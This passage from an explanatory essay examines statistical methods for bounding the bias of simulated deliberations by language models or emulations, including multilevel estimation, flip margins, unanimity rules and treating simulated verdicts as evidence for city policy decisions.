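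Take the panel emulated at three levels of detail, with 61% support at level 4, 54% at level 5 and 53% at level 6. Suppose single runs vary by 15 points, matched runs at levels 4 and 5 differ by amounts that vary by 5 points, and those at levels 5 and 6 by 2 points. If a run costs 1, 10 or 100 units depending on its level, the builder could use:

| What the builder runs | Number | Cost in units | Estimate |
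|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 alone | 3,200 runs | 3,200 | 61% |
| Levels 4 and 5 together | 320 pairs | 3,520 | −7 points |
| Levels 5 and 6 together | 40 pairs | 4,400 | −1 point |
| Total | | 11,120 | 53%, give or take 1 point |

Getting the same precision from level 6 alone would take 900 runs and use 90,000 units. The saving depends on the levels agreeing closely. Two language models that give 98% and 16% support for the same housing policy may have so little in common that running them in pairs cancels hardly any noise.

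The 1-point margin describes how precisely the builder knows the level 6 verdict. It does not include the finest level's own bias, as *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (2013) explains. *h- and p-refined Multilevel Monte Carlo Methods for Uncertainty Quantification* (2019), on structural engineering, likewise calls the estimate unbiased for the finest mesh, the most detailed division of a structure into small pieces. A flaw that all three emulations share would therefore remain in the 53%.

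Engineers bound the remaining bias by assuming how fast it shrinks. *Goal-Oriented Adaptive Finite Element Multilevel Monte Carlo with Convergence Rates* (2022) states the usual assumption, that the bias falls by at least a fixed factor with each level. If each change in the panel's support were at most a seventh of the previous one, all changes after level 6 would add up to no more than about 0.2 points. Mathematicians can justify such a factor for many physical equations, but for brains the only basis for it here is that a 7-point change happened to be followed by a 1-point change.

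Prediction-powered inference with the full correction is the same sum with two levels, where stand-ins are the lower level and real people, who are harder to sample, are the top level. Its bound is more useful because the top level is what the builder wants to know about. A builder can combine the methods by using multilevel estimation up to the best stand-in, then adding the difference between that stand-in and people.

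### When nobody has held the deliberation

That last difference is missing for a hundred-year deliberation because there are no matched cases. The interval is also undefined, since its formula divides by the number of matched cases, n.

Huang and colleagues construct an interval for a question that no person has answered, using other questions that people have answered. For each old question, they form an interval from the first k simulated answers, and they choose the largest k at which these intervals still rarely miss the human figures. They then form the new question's interval from k simulated answers. The coverage guarantee holds on average over a pool of questions, and requires that the old and new questions are random draws from it. With m old questions and a target of 95%, the guaranteed coverage is roughly 95% minus √(2/m). This is 85% for 200 questions and 75% for 50, although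 the actual coverage may be better. A city could use the method for ordinary planning decisions. But the guarantee would not apply to a question about what people would conclude after a century, because that is not a random draw from any set of questions that people have already settled.

A correction calculated for one case can fail in another, as the logic puzzle shows. On the original version, 84% of simulated groups that used step-by-step reasoning agreed on the correct answer, compared with 11% of human groups, so the correction would be −73 points. When the researchers replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic, the simulated figure fell to 24.7%. Nobody tested people on the new version, but the correction would put the human figure at −48%, which is impossible.

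### Assumptions that could replace a human sample

A builder without a human sample can still derive a bound from an assumption. The most direct assumption is a limit on how fast bias grows with the length of deliberation. Suppose the stand-ins overstate support by 10 points, give or take 4.9, after three days, and the builder assumes that each tenfold increase in length changes the bias by at most c points. A century is about 12,000 times as long as three days, or about 4.1 tenfold increases. After subtracting the 10 points, the builder has to allow for an error of up to 4.9 + 4.1c points. The last column of the table gives the support the stand-ins would have to show after a century for the builder to conclude that most real people would agree.

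| Assumed limit, c | Error to allow for | Simulated support needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 65% |
| 2 points | 13 points | 73% |
| 5 points | 25 points | 85% |
| 10 points | 46 points | No result would be enough |

Everything in the table except c follows from arithmetic, and a builder who wants a particular verdict has a reason to choose a small c. Publishing the results for several values would make that choice visible. Matched panels of different lengths could show that a proposed limit is too low, but not that it holds for a century, because two simulations can agree on every test short enough for people to finish and still disagree later.

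Experiments on people would better support a limit on bias if they showed that groups with different starting opinions reliably reach similar answers to a certain kind of question. There should also be a reason to expect the convergence to continue, such as calculations or measurements that keep exposing mistakes. A limit is therefore easier to defend for where buried waste would leak than for how much the safety of people in ten thousand years should count. The limit would have to cover both the starting error and the steady push in the growth model.

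For emulations, builders might instead assume that errors in the parts mostly cancel out. Suppose a million connections each shift a judgement by a millionth of a point. If the shifts are in random directions, the total is typically about a thousandth of a point, but if they are all in the same direction, it is a full point. Tests of single connections could put an upper bound on each error. To support the assumption that the errors mostly cancel, researchers would have to measure many connections in one animal and check whether their errors are correlated. They would also need evidence that small changes shift a judgement roughly in proportion to their size.

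A real panel's verdict can fall outside the range of results from a builder's stand-ins. In the Korean reactor study, the six models ended their debates with 31% to 49% support, while the real panel ended at 59%. Even if human verdicts were drawn from the same distribution as the models' verdicts, a human verdict would fall outside the range of six models two times in seven, or 29% of the time. To support the assumption that the truth lies within the range, a builder would need to count how often the verdicts of many real panels fell within it.

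### How much bias would reverse the verdict

Where no assumption is convincing, a builder can report the *flip margin*, which is how large the bias would have to be to change the answer. If a simple majority decides and simulated support is 62%, the flip margin is 12 points. Readers can compare it with errors measured elsewhere. Five of the six models in the reactor study missed the real panel's final figure by more than 12 points, so a margin of 12 is not reassuring. A margin of 35 would look safer, but one of the same models, when given full personas, understated Koreans' support for family tax benefits by 45 points.

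In a long deliberation, a tiny error in each round can add up to enough to reverse a verdict with a seemingly wide margin. Suppose the verdict is an average rating of 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it would reverse below 5. If 99% of any gap between stand-ins and people survives each round, an error that raises the stand-ins' average by 0.012 points per round eventually produces a gap of 1.2, which is the whole margin. For long deliberations, the builder should report the error per round that would reverse the verdict as well as the final margin.

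Flip margins are easy to calculate, but they can mislead. They are largest when the stand-ins are nearly unanimous, and language models often agree far more than people do. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose the environment over economic growth 100% of the time, which gives a margin of 50 points, while 68% of real Koreans chose it. The margin also covers only errors that can be expressed as a change in the vote. If every stand-in overlooked a third option that people would have preferred to both of the others, the margin would not reflect the mistake. Deciding how wide a margin is enough is also a value judgement, which falls to whoever sets the threshold.

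### Acting only on verdicts that hold across stand-ins

A stricter policy is to list all the defensible stand-ins and settings, run every one, and act only if they agree. This needs no probabilities and no choice of a best model. It would have prevented action on the Korean housing question, where the verdict depended on the model. But it would have allowed halting the reactors, because all six models made the same error.

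Acting only when all the stand-ins agree leads to indecision. If each of five stand-ins had an independent 90% chance of giving the usual verdict, all five would give it 59% of the time. With twenty stand-ins, the figure is 12%. A careful builder who adds more models and settings to the list will therefore act less often, even if every stand-in is quite good. Yudkowsky's proposal that a young AI should call a programmer or shut down when extrapolated wishes are too uncertain has a similar drawback.

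Indecision also favours existing policy. Suppose 19 of 20 defensible stand-ins would lift a city's ban on begging and one would keep it. Under the rule, the ban stays. In a neighbouring city with no ban, the same stand-ins would not agree to introduce one, so begging stays legal. The same simulated deliberation leaves the two cities with opposite policies because of their history. Keeping a policy that does serious harm is as much a decision as changing it. Anyone who benefits from the policy also has a reason to get one dissenting stand-in accepted as defensible, since one is enough to block a change.

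A builder can reduce this bias by treating the existing policy as one more option and comparing how bad a mistake each option could be. Suppose one stand-in values lifting a ban at +10, another values it at −2, and both value keeping it at 0. Lifting the ban could turn out 2 worse than keeping it, while keeping it could turn out 10 worse than lifting it, so lifting it has the smaller worst case. This method requires a common scale for different stand-ins' values, and there is no agreed way to construct one. A single stand-in that put the harm of lifting the ban at 1,000 would also decide the outcome, so the choice of which stand-ins count as defensible would matter even more.

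### Treating the verdict as evidence

The least demanding policy is to let a simulated verdict influence a decision without settling it. Suppose city officials think there is a 40% chance that residents would approve of a motorway after long reflection, and a simulated panel approves it. If such panels are right 70% of the time, whether or not residents would approve, the chance rises to 61%. If they are right 55% of the time, it rises only to 45%. A second panel should count for much less if it uses a similar model, because the two panels' mistakes are probably related. For three-day deliberations, comparisons with real panels could show which accuracy is closer to the truth. For deliberations lasting a century, nobody knows which is closer, and the result depends largely on the officials' initial 40%, even though the simulation was meant to reduce the influence of their present opinion.

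The simulated verdicts can also help choose which questions go to real people, an approach that Hullman and colleagues call simulate-then-validate. They describe it for experiments, where a model tries out many designs and researchers test the promising ones on people. They warn that when most of the effects being sought are small or absent, even a small bias in the model can fill the shortlist with false leads. A city that screened policies this way would also have to send some of the rejected ones to real panels, to find good policies that the simulation had wrongly rejected.

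If a verdict stays revisable, people can correct mistakes that no one could have bounded in advance, but correcting them takes time and money. The city can reverse a parking rule within a week, but it can't restore a valley after building a motorway through it. A promise to reconsider the motorway is therefore of little use unless the city also delays building it, and during the delay everyone who would have used the road has to go without it.

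Acting on a verdict can also change the evidence for revising it. Ten years after the motorway opens, residents will have moved to new suburbs and taken jobs that depend on it. If a new panel of real people approves of the road, they may do so because of those changes and not for the reasons that persuaded the simulated panel. Before the city acts, the builder should therefore record what the stand-ins predicted people would say, and why. Where possible, the city should first try a policy in a few randomly chosen districts, so that later panels can include people who have not lived with the result.
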